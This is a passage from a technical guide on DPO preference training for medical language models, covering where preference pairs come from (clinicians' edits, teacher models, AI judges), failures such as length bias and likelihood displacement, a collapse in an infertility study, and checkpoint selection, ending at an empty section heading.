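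GREEN also tended to favour longer reports, and training amplified this. Preferred reports were only 6.9% longer than rejected ones, but the DPO version of CheXagent with the best GREEN score wrote reports averaging 140 words, compared with 56 for the original model and 58 for the radiologists. Most of the extra text was repetition. For any report longer than the radiologist's, Hein and colleagues then divided the GREEN score by the ratio of the two lengths. When they used this adjusted score to choose the training settings, the average length fell to 69 words. However, they kept the original pairs, so the labels still favoured longer reports.

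A large length difference in the pairs doesn't always have this effect. For CheXagent-2, the preferred reports were 19.3% longer, but DPO raised the average length only from 47 to 61 words, close to the radiologists' average. The original model's reports were too short, so some of the added length was probably useful.

Similarity to a radiologist's report is evidence that a model's report is accurate, but radiologists choose what to mention. A model that correctly describes an old rib fracture may score lower if the radiologist left it out as irrelevant. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) adds that reports mix important findings with clinically irrelevant differences in wording, and that ordinary DPO on whole reports doesn't separate the two.

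Radiologists also use information that the model may lack, such as an earlier X-ray. One example in the CheXalign paper shows this problem as well as the benefit of training. The original CheXagent-2 missed fluid around both lungs, and the DPO version found it. But the DPO version also described two features as "stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier image. The original had implied such a comparison once.

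The CheXbert scores measure agreement with the radiologists' reports, so they don't show mistakes in those reports. Hein and colleagues had one radiologist mark up the output for three selected cases, and acknowledge that a proper evaluation would need a larger study with radiologists.

### Clinicians' edits

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which a clinician corrects before signing. Every correction could provide a preference pair, with the edited note preferred to the draft. Of the four substitutes, these pairs come closest to clinician labels, because a clinician who knew the patient decided that the draft needed changing. Collecting them also requires no extra work from the clinician.

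Clinicians' edits are difficult to use as training data because they often add information that wasn't in the model's input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed notes from 30,000 consultations in more than 50 specialties, all drafted by a commercial AI scribe. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a clinical change that the model's input didn't support. Such an edit may be correct, since the clinician could have examined the patient or read a new test result, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to make statements without evidence.

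The table applies their categories to an invented patient who takes warfarin. INR is a measure of how slowly the blood clots.

| The clinician's change to the draft | Type of edit | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adds that the patient takes ibuprofen, which she mentioned during the consultation | Grounded: the model had this information and missed it | Keep |
| Adds that today's INR is 3.8, after checking the result on another screen | Ungrounded: the result wasn't in the model's input | Undo before training |
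| Changes "year old" to "y.o." | Personal: other clinicians write it differently | Undo, unless the hospital has a standard style |

Hospitals don't publish their clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some to test their effect on training. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

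Training on the revised summaries brought the models closer to clinicians' summaries on several measures but also increased the number of unsupported statements. The team then used a language model to split each revision into edits, classify them and reverse the ungrounded and personal ones. Training on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported statements.

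These models learned to reproduce the edited text, as in SFT. The risk may be greater with DPO, because the draft and the edited note are mostly identical. If the only difference is an INR the clinician added, training on the pair rewards the model for adding an INR. Filtering would remove the pair, but where possible it is better to give the model access to test results, so that the same edit becomes a useful correction.

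Developers can also reverse the process by starting with a good summary and adding errors to it. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023), the original summary was the preferred answer and the version with added errors was the rejected one. This avoids rewarding facts that only the editing clinician knew, provided the notes support the original summary. But the model learns to avoid the added errors, which may differ from the ones it makes.

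Clinicians may leave a draft unedited because they are in a hurry or overlook a mistake, so a lack of edits doesn't prove that they approved of it. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to notice because the clinician has to remember what should be there. A mistake that survives editing appears in both texts of the pair, so DPO does little to make it less likely.

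Edits also come only from drafts that clinicians chose to use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. When a draft is bad enough, a clinician may write a new reply instead, and a system that records only edits will miss the most serious failures. Developers could save these replies too, but they couldn't tell from an unused draft whether the clinician had rejected it or never opened it.

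According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, little research has directly compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed. A hospital with its own records could therefore learn a good deal by reviewing a few hundred edits before training on any of them. A clinician could mark whether the model had access to the information in each edit and whether colleagues would have made the same change.

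### Stronger models as teachers

Another way to make pairs is to assume that a stronger model's answer is always better. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this assumption in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* to train LLaMA-Clinic, a model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The stronger model was Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

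The team's DistillDirect method is a form of iterative DPO in which Gemini's note on a conversation is always the preferred answer and the current policy's note on the same conversation is always the rejected one. The team completed three rounds.

DistillDirect made the notes much more like Gemini's. In the "Assessment and Plan" section, where a doctor explains the diagnosis and treatment, the selected version's word overlap with Gemini's notes rose from 0.31 after SFT to 0.52. Some of this gain reversed an earlier drop, since the original Llama 2 chat model had scored 0.45 before any medical training.

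DistillDirect's assumption that Gemini writes the better note becomes less reliable as the policy improves. If the policy's note is better, DistillDirect still trains the policy to prefer Gemini's. The team reviewed notes by hand in each round to check that Gemini's were generally better. They also told Gemini to follow a note format that a group of internal medicine doctors had agreed on, so at least the style of the preferred notes reflected doctors' views. They warn that this format may not suit other specialties or organisations.

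After DistillDirect, LLaMA-Clinic also learned from clinicians' comparisons. Three physicians chose the best and worst of three notes for each prompt and corrected small mistakes in the best one. The team used these choices for two more rounds of DPO. The final ratings therefore don't measure what Gemini's notes contributed on their own.

Three other physicians rated notes for 40 test conversations without knowing who had written them. In the abstract, the average rating for the "Assessment and Plan" section's readiness for use is 4.2 out of 5 for LLaMA-Clinic and 4.1 for physicians; the main text gives 4.1 and 4.0. The difference is only 0.1 in both cases, and the team didn't test whether it was statistically significant. LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored slightly lower than the physicians' for accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small errors in a note that needs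 less editing. Gemini, the teacher model, had the highest overall scores on all three criteria, but LLaMA-Clinic was much cheaper to run, at an estimated $800 per million notes compared with $3,500 for Gemini.

Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, used doctors' own replies as the rejected answers. They started with real online consultations, in which doctors often reply very briefly, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 50,000 of them so that the patient sounded anxious or upset and the doctor more reassuring. The rewritten replies became the preferred answers.

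A model that specialises in emotions then rated how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the answers were. DPO raised a small Llama model's average score from 0.54 to 0.67, but instructing the untrained model to respond to the patient's emotions raised it to 0.64. The DPO model's answers also shared fewer words with the doctors' original replies, scoring 23.8 compared with 27.3 for the SFT model. Word overlap is a crude measure of medical accuracy, and a decline is unsurprising because the training makes the doctors' replies less likely.

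Training on these pairs assumes that the rewriting changed only the tone. If GPT-4o mini left out a warning or added a false reassurance, DPO would train the model to favour that change too. A kinder reply also isn't necessarily more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulated comparison in which health professionals rated 10 replies by GPT-3.5 and 10 by doctors. The AI replies scored higher for empathy and readability, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

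### AI judges

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers for less than the cost of a few hours of a physician's time. The result depends heavily on the question it receives. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, started with 4,000 pairs of replies to Chinese patients. One reply in each pair was based on a real doctor's and the other came from ChatGPT. GPT-4 then labelled the pairs in three ways:

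- It chose the better reply directly.
- It scored each reply against rules that experts had written from a flowchart of a consultation, such as collecting symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis.
- It planned a consultation for the particular patient and chose the reply that fitted the plan better.

The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. They tested the resulting models on 72 simulated patients who revealed symptoms only when asked, then scored each conversation by hand against a checklist.

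| Labels | Key symptoms found | Appropriate tests suggested | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's direct choice | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4 with its own plan | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

Training on GPT-4's direct choices made the model worse at finding symptoms, because GPT-4 tended to prefer ChatGPT's replies, which rarely asked questions. When given the expert rules, GPT-4 tended to prefer the doctors' replies. A patient who asks about ibuprofen might like an immediate, complete answer, but a doctor would first want to know which other medicines the patient takes. With a different starting model, training on direct choices reduced symptom finding only slightly, from 15.9% to 14.5%, while the other two methods again improved it.

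The last row of the table reflects new replies as well as better labels. When GPT-4 followed its own plan, it rated about 60% of the pairs as equivalent, usually because neither reply fitted the plan. GPT-4 was then given another prompt to write a better reply, which was labelled as preferred over both originals. Training only on pairs with the new replies raised symptom finding to 54.5%, but made the model worse at answering patients' questions directly.

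A judge can also check facts instead of choosing between whole answers. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, developed such a method, VERI-DPO, for summaries of hospital stays:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes eight summaries from the same extracts of a patient's record.
2. A program splits each summary into claims and searches the record for evidence on each one.
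3. A smaller judge, the verifier, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the record.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score for each summary.
5. A high-scoring and a low-scoring summary become a preference pair if they contain a similar number of claims.

The verifier had learned from clinicians' labels on individual claims, so clinicians did influence the training, though they never compared two summaries. Leaving aside penalties for repetition and stock phrases, the score is

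supported claims − 3 × contradicted claims − 0.5 × claims not addressed + 0.25 × total claims (counting at most 12)

The formula prevents a summary from being preferred just because it makes very few claims. A summary with five supported claims and no others scores 6.25, while one with ten supported claims and two contradicted ones scores 7. Without the contradictions, the longer summary would score 12.5. The team also rejected any pair whose summaries differed by more than six claims. They obtained 1,513 pairs from 72 patients.

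On new patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the verifier, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o. The true improvement is probably closer to GPT-4o's estimate, because the verifier also chose the training pairs. In 100 blinded comparisons, two researchers in the field considered the DPO summary more faithful to the record 56 times and the original model's summary 18 times. The rest were ties or other responses. The paper doesn't describe the researchers as clinicians.

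SFT on the preferred summaries alone didn't reduce contradicted claims. On the patients the team used to choose settings, 11.8% of claims were contradicted after SFT, compared with 10.4% for the original model and 1.6% after DPO. The model had written the preferred summaries itself, so it learned little from imitating them, and DPO's improvement came from contrasting them with the rejected ones.

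Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, also trained a model on its own mistakes. They used a Gemini model to find defects in the model's reports and built 1,804 preference pairs from the results. Three ultrasound specialists then compared the trained model's reports with physicians' originals. The specialists preferred the model's report in 12% of cases and considered it equivalent in another 72%, and in the other 16% it was worse. These comparisons are more informative than another AI score, but they reflect the whole training process, including SFT on more than 21,000 synthetic examples.

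### How far AI judges agree with physicians

Dou and colleagues say that GPT-4's preferences differ markedly from physicians', but don't report how often the two agree. VERI-DPO compares its verifier's labels with clinicians' for individual claims. When the verifier labelled a claim as contradicted by the record with high confidence, clinicians agreed only 29% of the time. The verifier identified only 18% of the claims that clinicians had labelled as contradicted.

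Such a judge can still produce useful pairs, because claims with those confident warnings are more likely to be contradicted than claims without them. About 8% of all claims were contradicted, so the figures imply a rate of 29% among claims with a warning and about 7% among the rest. Suppose one summary of ten claims has four warnings and another has none. If each warning is equally reliable, the first will contain about 1.6 contradictions on average and the second 0.7. The verifier is too inaccurate to correct a patient's record, but it can often pick the better of two very different summaries.

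Before using an AI judge, a group should have clinicians compare a sample of the same pairs and measure how often they agree with the judge. If they agree on about 70% of 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because physicians often disagree with one another, as they did in the ClinAlign project.

Whether the judge's disagreements with clinicians follow a pattern matters as much as how many there are. If 30% of its labels are wrong at random, the group would need about six times as many pairs by the rough rule in the previous section, which is feasible when labels cost little. But if the judge consistently prefers replies that don't ask questions, more pairs will only make the model more likely to leave questions out. The group should therefore read the pairs on which the judge and the clinicians disagree, and check whether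 the judge's choices tend to be longer, more reassuring or less likely to ask for missing information.

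## Training on the pairs and recognising failure

A DPO run on a few thousand pairs takes hours. A failed run can look much like a successful one because the loss falls in both, so a group has to decide before training which pairs to hold out and what else to measure.

### Setting up the run

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on example answers (SFT) until the loss on held-out examples stops improving.
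2. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model.
3. Divide the preference pairs into training and validation sets, by patient and by clinician.
4. Choose a beta and a learning rate, which sets the size of each update.
5. Train for one pass over the pairs, saving several copies of the model along the way.
6. Test each copy on the model's real tasks and keep the best one.

Dividing by patient keeps all pairs from one person's record in either the training set or the validation set. Otherwise the model could do well on validation pairs because it had already seen the patient's history. Dividing by clinician shows whether the model has learned preferences that other clinicians share. Suppose 12 pharmacists have judged 250 pairs each. The group could keep two pharmacists' 500 pairs out of training, along with the other ten's pairs for some patients. If the implicit reward predicts the ten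 pharmacists' choices about new patients 74% of the time, but the two held-out pharmacists' choices only 62% of the time, the model has partly learned the ten pharmacists' personal habits.

Three medical projects show how much the settings vary. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to plan fertility treatment. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIRE-MPO, a method for models that read medical images. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* presents DPO-Clin, a method for training models to write reports on chest X-rays.

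| | Infertility | FIRE-MPO | DPO-Clin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Passes over the pairs | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The infertility team's learning rate for DPO was one hundredth of its rate for SFT. A group with no experience of its own could start cautiously with four short runs, trying betas of 0.1 and 0.3 with each of the two lower learning rates.

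### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The table shows this for the warfarin pair, with beta at 0.1. The middle column repeats the earlier example, and the last column shows another way to reach the same margin.

| | At the start | Warning more likely | Both less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the warning | −40 | −38 | −44 |
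| Log probability of the reassurance | −38 | −41 | −47 |
| Implicit reward of the warning | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Implicit reward of the reassurance | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the last column, the model is 55 times less likely to write the preferred warning than it was before training. The lost probability has gone to texts outside the pair. This does no harm if those texts give the same warning in different words, but they could also give worse advice.

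*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. In the worst cases, probability moved from the preferred answer to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make it less safe. The paper attributes these failures to pairs whose two answers are too similar.

A simple model shows how this could happen with the warfarin question. Suppose the model represents each answer only by a score for permissiveness: 0 for "never take ibuprofen", 1 for "don't take it before asking your prescriber" and 3 for "ibuprofen is fine". Pharmacists compare the two cautious answers and prefer the one about asking the prescriber. The model can learn this preference only by favouring permissive answers in general, including "ibuprofen is fine".

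| | Never take it (rejected) | Ask first (preferred) | It's fine (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| After some training | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| After more training | 2% | 14% | 84% |

The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 and then to 0.598 because the preferred answer keeps becoming more likely relative to the rejected one, even as the dangerous answer becomes the most likely of all. The same mechanism made a clear warning more likely in the earlier example of training on a vague answer, where the answers happened to be arranged more favourably.

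One remedy is to remove the riskiest pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score, CHES, that compares the model's internal representations of the two answers. In its experiments, filtering out pairs with high scores prevented the loss of safety.

Another remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely:

DPO loss − λ · log π(y_w | x)

Here λ sets the strength of the extra term. For the warfarin pair, the term adds 38λ to the middle column and 44λ to the last, so the two outcomes no longer have the same loss. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such a term on two models that answer questions about medical images. With one set of pairs, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 42.0% for LLaVA-Med but fell from 53.2% to 51.7% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Adding the term therefore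 doesn't remove the need to check what the model writes.

The easiest safeguard is to record the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, since training software has to calculate both anyway. A small fall in the log probability of preferred answers is a reason to read some of the model's new output, and a steep fall is a reason to stop training.

### Collapse in the second pass

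The infertility study shows how quickly DPO can ruin a model. Liu and colleagues used 8,201 records from one hospital in Chengdu, China, dated 2020 to 2022. From details such as a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and history, the model had to give:

- the type of infertility;
- an initial diagnosis;
- one of 11 treatments, such as standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF);
- one of 12 regimens for stimulating the ovaries;
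- a starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone used for stimulation.

The model also had to explain its reasoning. Doctors had recorded the decisions in patients' charts, but ChatGPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the training examples, following samples that two physicians had curated.

After SFT, the team chose 1,678 samples for further training. Fifty covered two rare or difficult treatments, 628 came from categories that the SFT model often confused, and 1,000 were a general mixture. According to Liu, Long and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, the charted answer was always the preferred one and the SFT model's answer the rejected one. No clinician compared the two answers, so the preference labels are not clinician labels.

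Under this rule, DPO treated the SFT model's answer as the worse one even in 300 general samples where that answer already matched the charted treatment and regimen. In those pairs, the label could reflect only differences in the other fields, the reasoning or the wording.

The team trained on 90% of the samples, eight at a time, for about 190 updates per pass. It then tested each model on 821 other cases.

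| | SFT | DPO, 1 pass | DPO, 2 passes | DPO, up to 10 passes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type correct | 92.6% | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment correct | 73.8% | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% | 76.5% |
| Regimen correct | 63.7% | 60.9% | 38% | 18% | 62.4% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | not reported | not reported | 89.4% |
| Average dose error (international units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 44.9 |

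"Correct" here means the model agreed with the chart. After two passes, the DPO model chose the charted treatment 12% of the time. A program that always answered "standard IVF" would have scored 59%. The SFT model already chose the common treatments too often, so many rejected answers probably contained standard IVF. DPO may therefore have taught the model to avoid that answer even where it was right. The model may also have stopped writing answers in a form the scoring program recognised. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations.

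The ten-pass run used early stopping, which ends training once the loss on validation pairs stops improving. This didn't prevent the collapse, so the validation loss was probably still falling while accuracy fell. Early stopping only detects problems that affect the measure it tracks, so for a treatment planner that measure should include treatment accuracy.

Liu and colleagues kept the one-pass model, although its success at naming at least one correct diagnosis had already fallen by more than half. A group that looked only at average accuracy on type, treatment and regimen would have missed this failure, because the model scored 76.0%, close to the SFT model's 76.7%.

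DPO-Clin trained for five passes, at a learning rate 33 times as high, and still improved clinical accuracy, so two passes are not a general limit. The projects differ in many ways, but it may be important that DPO-Clin leaves out pairs in which the rejected report contains no clinical errors.

### What the specialists preferred

GRPO had the highest average accuracy in the infertility study. Its reward weighted the treatment and regimen at 0.3 each and the infertility type and dose at 0.2 each, and did not score the reasoning. A dose within 25 units of the charted dose earned full credit, and one within 50 earned half.

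Two reproductive medicine specialists then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model had written each answer. They compared the SFT and GRPO answers with the charted plan, which included an explanation written by ChatGPT-4o and checked by specialists. They chose the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. No expert reviewed the DPO answers, so the study can't show whether specialists would have liked them.

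Liu and colleagues call this an alignment paradox, in which training that improves measured accuracy may make answers less convincing to clinicians. The evidence for both parts of this claim is thin. GRPO's average accuracy was only 0.45 points above SFT's, and SFT did slightly better on regimen and dose. GRPO got 22 more cases right on treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It improved more at naming every charted diagnosis, from 16.1% to 20.3% of cases, as judged by another language model.

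The two specialists' preference for SFT over GRPO was statistically significant, but it came mostly from one of them, who chose SFT in 77.5% of direct comparisons, while the other chose it in 54%. Both co-wrote the paper. On scales from 1 to 5, the SFT answers averaged 4.17 for reasoning and 4.21 for feasibility, against 4.08 and 4.09 for GRPO. These differences were significant in the preprint's analysis but not in the journal version's revised one.

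The specialists gave the same mark in only 41% of ratings, although they were within a point of each other in 94%. Weighted kappa was 0.05, but this is hard to interpret because 86% of all marks were 4 or 5. A measure less affected by lopsided ratings was also low, at 0.32.

The feasibility marks were almost unrelated to whether the dose matched the chart, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to train on such judgements. SFT plans averaged 4.23 when the dose matched exactly and 4.19 when it didn't. GRPO plans averaged 4.07 and 4.10. Several starting doses may be reasonable for one patient, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. But if the specialists were judging the plan's overall coherence, as Liu and colleagues believe, a preference between two whole plans would be very weak evidence of which dose was better.

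The specialists also found unsupported statements in 18.5% of SFT judgements and 15% of GRPO judgements. Most of the 67 were harmless additions, but 10 could have led to real harm. The team considers both models unfit for clinical use. The results come from one centre and may not apply where doctors favour other treatments.

Average scores also hid opposite changes for different patients. With GRPO, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall rose from 56 to 77 for a form of genetic embryo testing, though with only 16 test cases. The score fell from 60 to 54 for standard intracytoplasmic sperm injection, in which a laboratory injects a single sperm into the egg. The decision to use this treatment depends heavily on sperm quality, which the records described only in free text.

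### Why one label for a whole answer teaches poorly

A preference label doesn't identify the words that made one answer better. Suppose two answers about paracetamol differ in their opening, tone and order, and one also gives a dangerous dose. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 0.5 requires the two answers' log ratios to differ by 5. The DPO loss is the same whether training changes the log probability of the dose by 5 or changes the log probabilities of 50 unimportant tokens by 0.1 each to reach that margin.

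Over thousands of varied pairs, the unimportant differences may cancel out and leave the medical ones. They won't cancel out if the preferred answers always differ from the rejected ones in the same unimportant way, and a small clinical dataset may contain only a few pairs about any particular dose.

FIRE-MPO tackles this by making pairs that differ in only a few words:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
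2. If the answer is wrong, another language model corrects only the wrong words. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.
3. If the answer is right, the other model inserts a plausible mistake to make a rejected answer.
4. A program makes a second copy of the image, with visual noise over the region that the question concerns.

The loss is

−log σ(m) − 0.1 · log σ(m′) + 0.01 · KL

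The margin m counts only the words that differ. In m′, noise covers the relevant region of the image and the preference is reversed, which discourages the model from guessing the right answer without evidence. The last term penalises token-by-token differences from the reference model.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, and Qwen3-VL, a general one, and tested them on two sets of questions and one of chest X-ray reports. The medical model averaged 61.2 before this training, 64.5 after DPO and 69.7 after FIRE-MPO. The general model averaged 63.2 before training, fell slightly to 62.7 after DPO and reached 67.4 after FIRE-MPO. FIRE-MPO's lead over the best competing method was smaller, at 1.6 points for the medical model and 1.3 for the general one.

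The team also examined which words each trained model had learned to reward. Three versions of HuatuoGPT-Vision scored the same correct X-ray reports, and a program recorded which version gave the medical words the highest reward. This was the FIRE-MPO version for 59% of reports, the MMedPO version, whose training weights pairs by clinical importance, for 27%, and the DPO version for 14%. Chance would give each version 33%. These percentages count reports and don't measure how much of a version's reward went to medical words. FIRE-MPO's result is unsurprising, since its loss rewards those words directly.

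Further tests separated the effect of the pairs from that of the loss. The figures are accuracy on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions.

| Pairs | DPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in the short style of the dataset | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| The model's own answer with a few words changed | 64.3% | 68.1% |

A team can therefore gain something from better pairs without changing the DPO loss. The new loss also needs its KL penalty. Without it, the score for X-ray reports was 58.4, well below the untrained model's 71.6. With a penalty in either direction, or both, the score was between 78.8 and 81.0. The noisy images contributed much less, raising the overall average from 69.3 to 69.7.

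Training on such small edits seems to conflict with the warning in *Unintentional Unalignment* about similar answers. The accuracy results suggest that any displacement did little harm here, but the KL penalty may have helped, and SLAKE's short answers limit how far the outputs can drift. A group that trains on edited pairs with the ordinary DPO loss should monitor the preferred answers' log probabilities especially closely.

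Language models made all of FIRE-MPO's edits. In a project with clinician labels, pharmacists could highlight the words they based their choice on, which would take a few more seconds per pair. The training loss could then give those words more weight.

### Nine versions of DPO on medical images

A model may improve after DPO only because it received extra training. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing nine versions of DPO with SFT, using the same 10,000 source examples for each model. The preferred answers came from existing training data or from the model itself. In some versions, GPT-4o inserted errors into the rejected answer, while others altered the image.

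On questions about images, SFT raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy from 38.7% to 41.0%, and the nine versions of DPO reached between 39.0% and 42.0%. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy was 51.9% with SFT and between 49.6% and 53.2% with DPO. SFT alone therefore provided most of the apparent benefit of DPO.

Two experts also checked 40 image captions and 40 X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med for misread images. In the table, completeness is the share of statements in the reference report that also appear in the model's report.

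| | Questions correct | Report completeness | Captions with a severe misreading | Reports with a severe misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 15.8% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 41.0% | 11.0% | 85% | 77.5% |
| DPO with GPT-4o's errors | 41.3% | 11.0% | 50% | 57.5% |
| MMedPO | 40.1% | 10.8% | 67.5% | 60% |

The paper stresses that DPO's benefits are inconsistent, but DPO did better in the experts' review than on the automatic scores. DPO with GPT-4o's errors matched SFT on questions and completeness, but it severely misread 20 captions, compared with 34 for SFT. The reports may have improved partly because the writing became vaguer. The experts marked 9 of the untrained model's reports as too imprecise about location (for example, "right lung" for "right lower lobe"), compared with 22 after DPO and 24 after SFT.

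The team then built 10,000 pairs around four mistakes the experts had often seen: naming the wrong type of image, confusing left and right, naming the wrong body part and being vague about location. GPT-4o changed only the relevant word in each rejected answer. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy to 45.5%, and versions that also contrasted images did no better. Choosing pairs that matched the model's mistakes helped more than any change to the loss.

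This is encouraging for clinical projects, because clinicians can find a model's frequent mistakes by reviewing a few dozen answers. The evidence is still limited, because the same keyword lists defined the training errors and sorted the test questions into types, and the experts didn't review the improved model.

### Answers that grow or shrink

Length is one of the easiest differences for DPO to learn, because small changes to each token's log probability add up to a larger total in longer answers. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.05, an answer of 100 tokens gains 5 and one of 20 tokens gains 1. At a beta of 0.1, that produces a margin of 0.4 in favour of the longer answer without any change in medical content.

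When preferred answers tend to be longer, as they were on MedArena, training on the pairs can teach the model to write longer answers. In an extreme case, CheXagent's reports grew from 56 to 140 words. A group can detect the problem by measuring accuracy separately on validation pairs where the preferred answer is longer and on those where it is shorter. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in 70% of pairs, and the implicit reward ranks 85% of those correctly but only 45% of the rest. Its overall accuracy of 73% looks acceptable, but it does worse than chance when the shorter answer is preferred.

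The opposite happens when developers use short reference answers as the preferred text. In Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues' experiments, the model learned during DPO to copy the length of the references. It ranked the training pairs more accurately without becoming more accurate about medicine. When asked whether the angles between the diaphragm and ribs looked normal on one X-ray, the original model correctly said yes and explained why, but after DPO it answered "No".

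Writing both answers in the same style reduces this problem. On SLAKE, accuracy was 56.6% when the preferred answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. It rose to 62.1% when both were in the reference style and 63.6% when both were in the model's style. On VQA-RAD, another set of radiology questions, the reference style did best, so consistency within the pair seems to matter more than which style is used.

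DPO-Clin's results for X-ray reports are similar. Its method has GPT-4o rewrite the model's report to agree with the radiologist's findings while keeping the model's phrasing. When the researchers used the radiologists' original text instead, word overlap with the reference reports rose very slightly, but the CheXbert score for agreement on findings fell from 0.654 to 0.638. That was still higher than the model's score of 0.627 before DPO.

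Clinician labels have an advantage here if both answers come from the same SFT model, because the answers then share a style, whereas a chart or report usually differs in style from the model output it is paired with. The two answers can still differ in length, so the group should balance the training set by removing some pairs in which the longer answer won.

### Choosing which copy to keep

The invented training log below shows how these checks are used together. A hospital trains a model on 2,400 pharmacist labels, 64 at a time, so one pass takes 38 updates. The hospital also has 300 dose questions with known answers.

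| Updates | Loss on validation pairs | Average change in log probability of preferred answers | Median length of new answers | Dose questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 120 words | 81% |
| 10 | 0.672 | +0.4 | 124 words | 82% |
| 20 | 0.651 | −0.3 | 131 words | 84% |
| 30 | 0.633 | −2.5 | 158 words | 83% |
| 38 | 0.620 | −6.1 | 190 words | 76% |

The last copy has the lowest loss, but its answers are more than 50% longer than the original model's, it has become much less likely to write the answers the pharmacists preferred, and it gets more doses wrong than before training. The hospital should keep the copy from update 20. The copy from update 30 does about as well on doses, since a one-point difference on 300 questions means little, but it is already becoming less likely to write the preferred answers, and its new answers are getting longer.

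## Testing whether the trained model is clinically better

The checks during training help a group choose the best version of its model, but they can't show that this version gives patients better advice. The table lists five further tests, ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence of clinical benefit.

| Test | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | The model has learned preferences that apply to new pairs | Whether it writes good answers |
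| Blinded comparison by clinicians who gave no training labels | Other clinicians also prefer its answers | Whether those answers are correct, and how often it makes rare, serious mistakes |
| Count of errors by severity | How often its answers contain mistakes that reviewers recognise | Whether anyone would act on the mistakes |
| Use in real work | How the model changes clinicians' decisions | Whether the new decisions improve health |
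| Patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Which part of the system helped |

Exam scores are no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But an exam can still show whether preference training has damaged a small model's knowledge.

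### Held-out pairs and blinded comparisons

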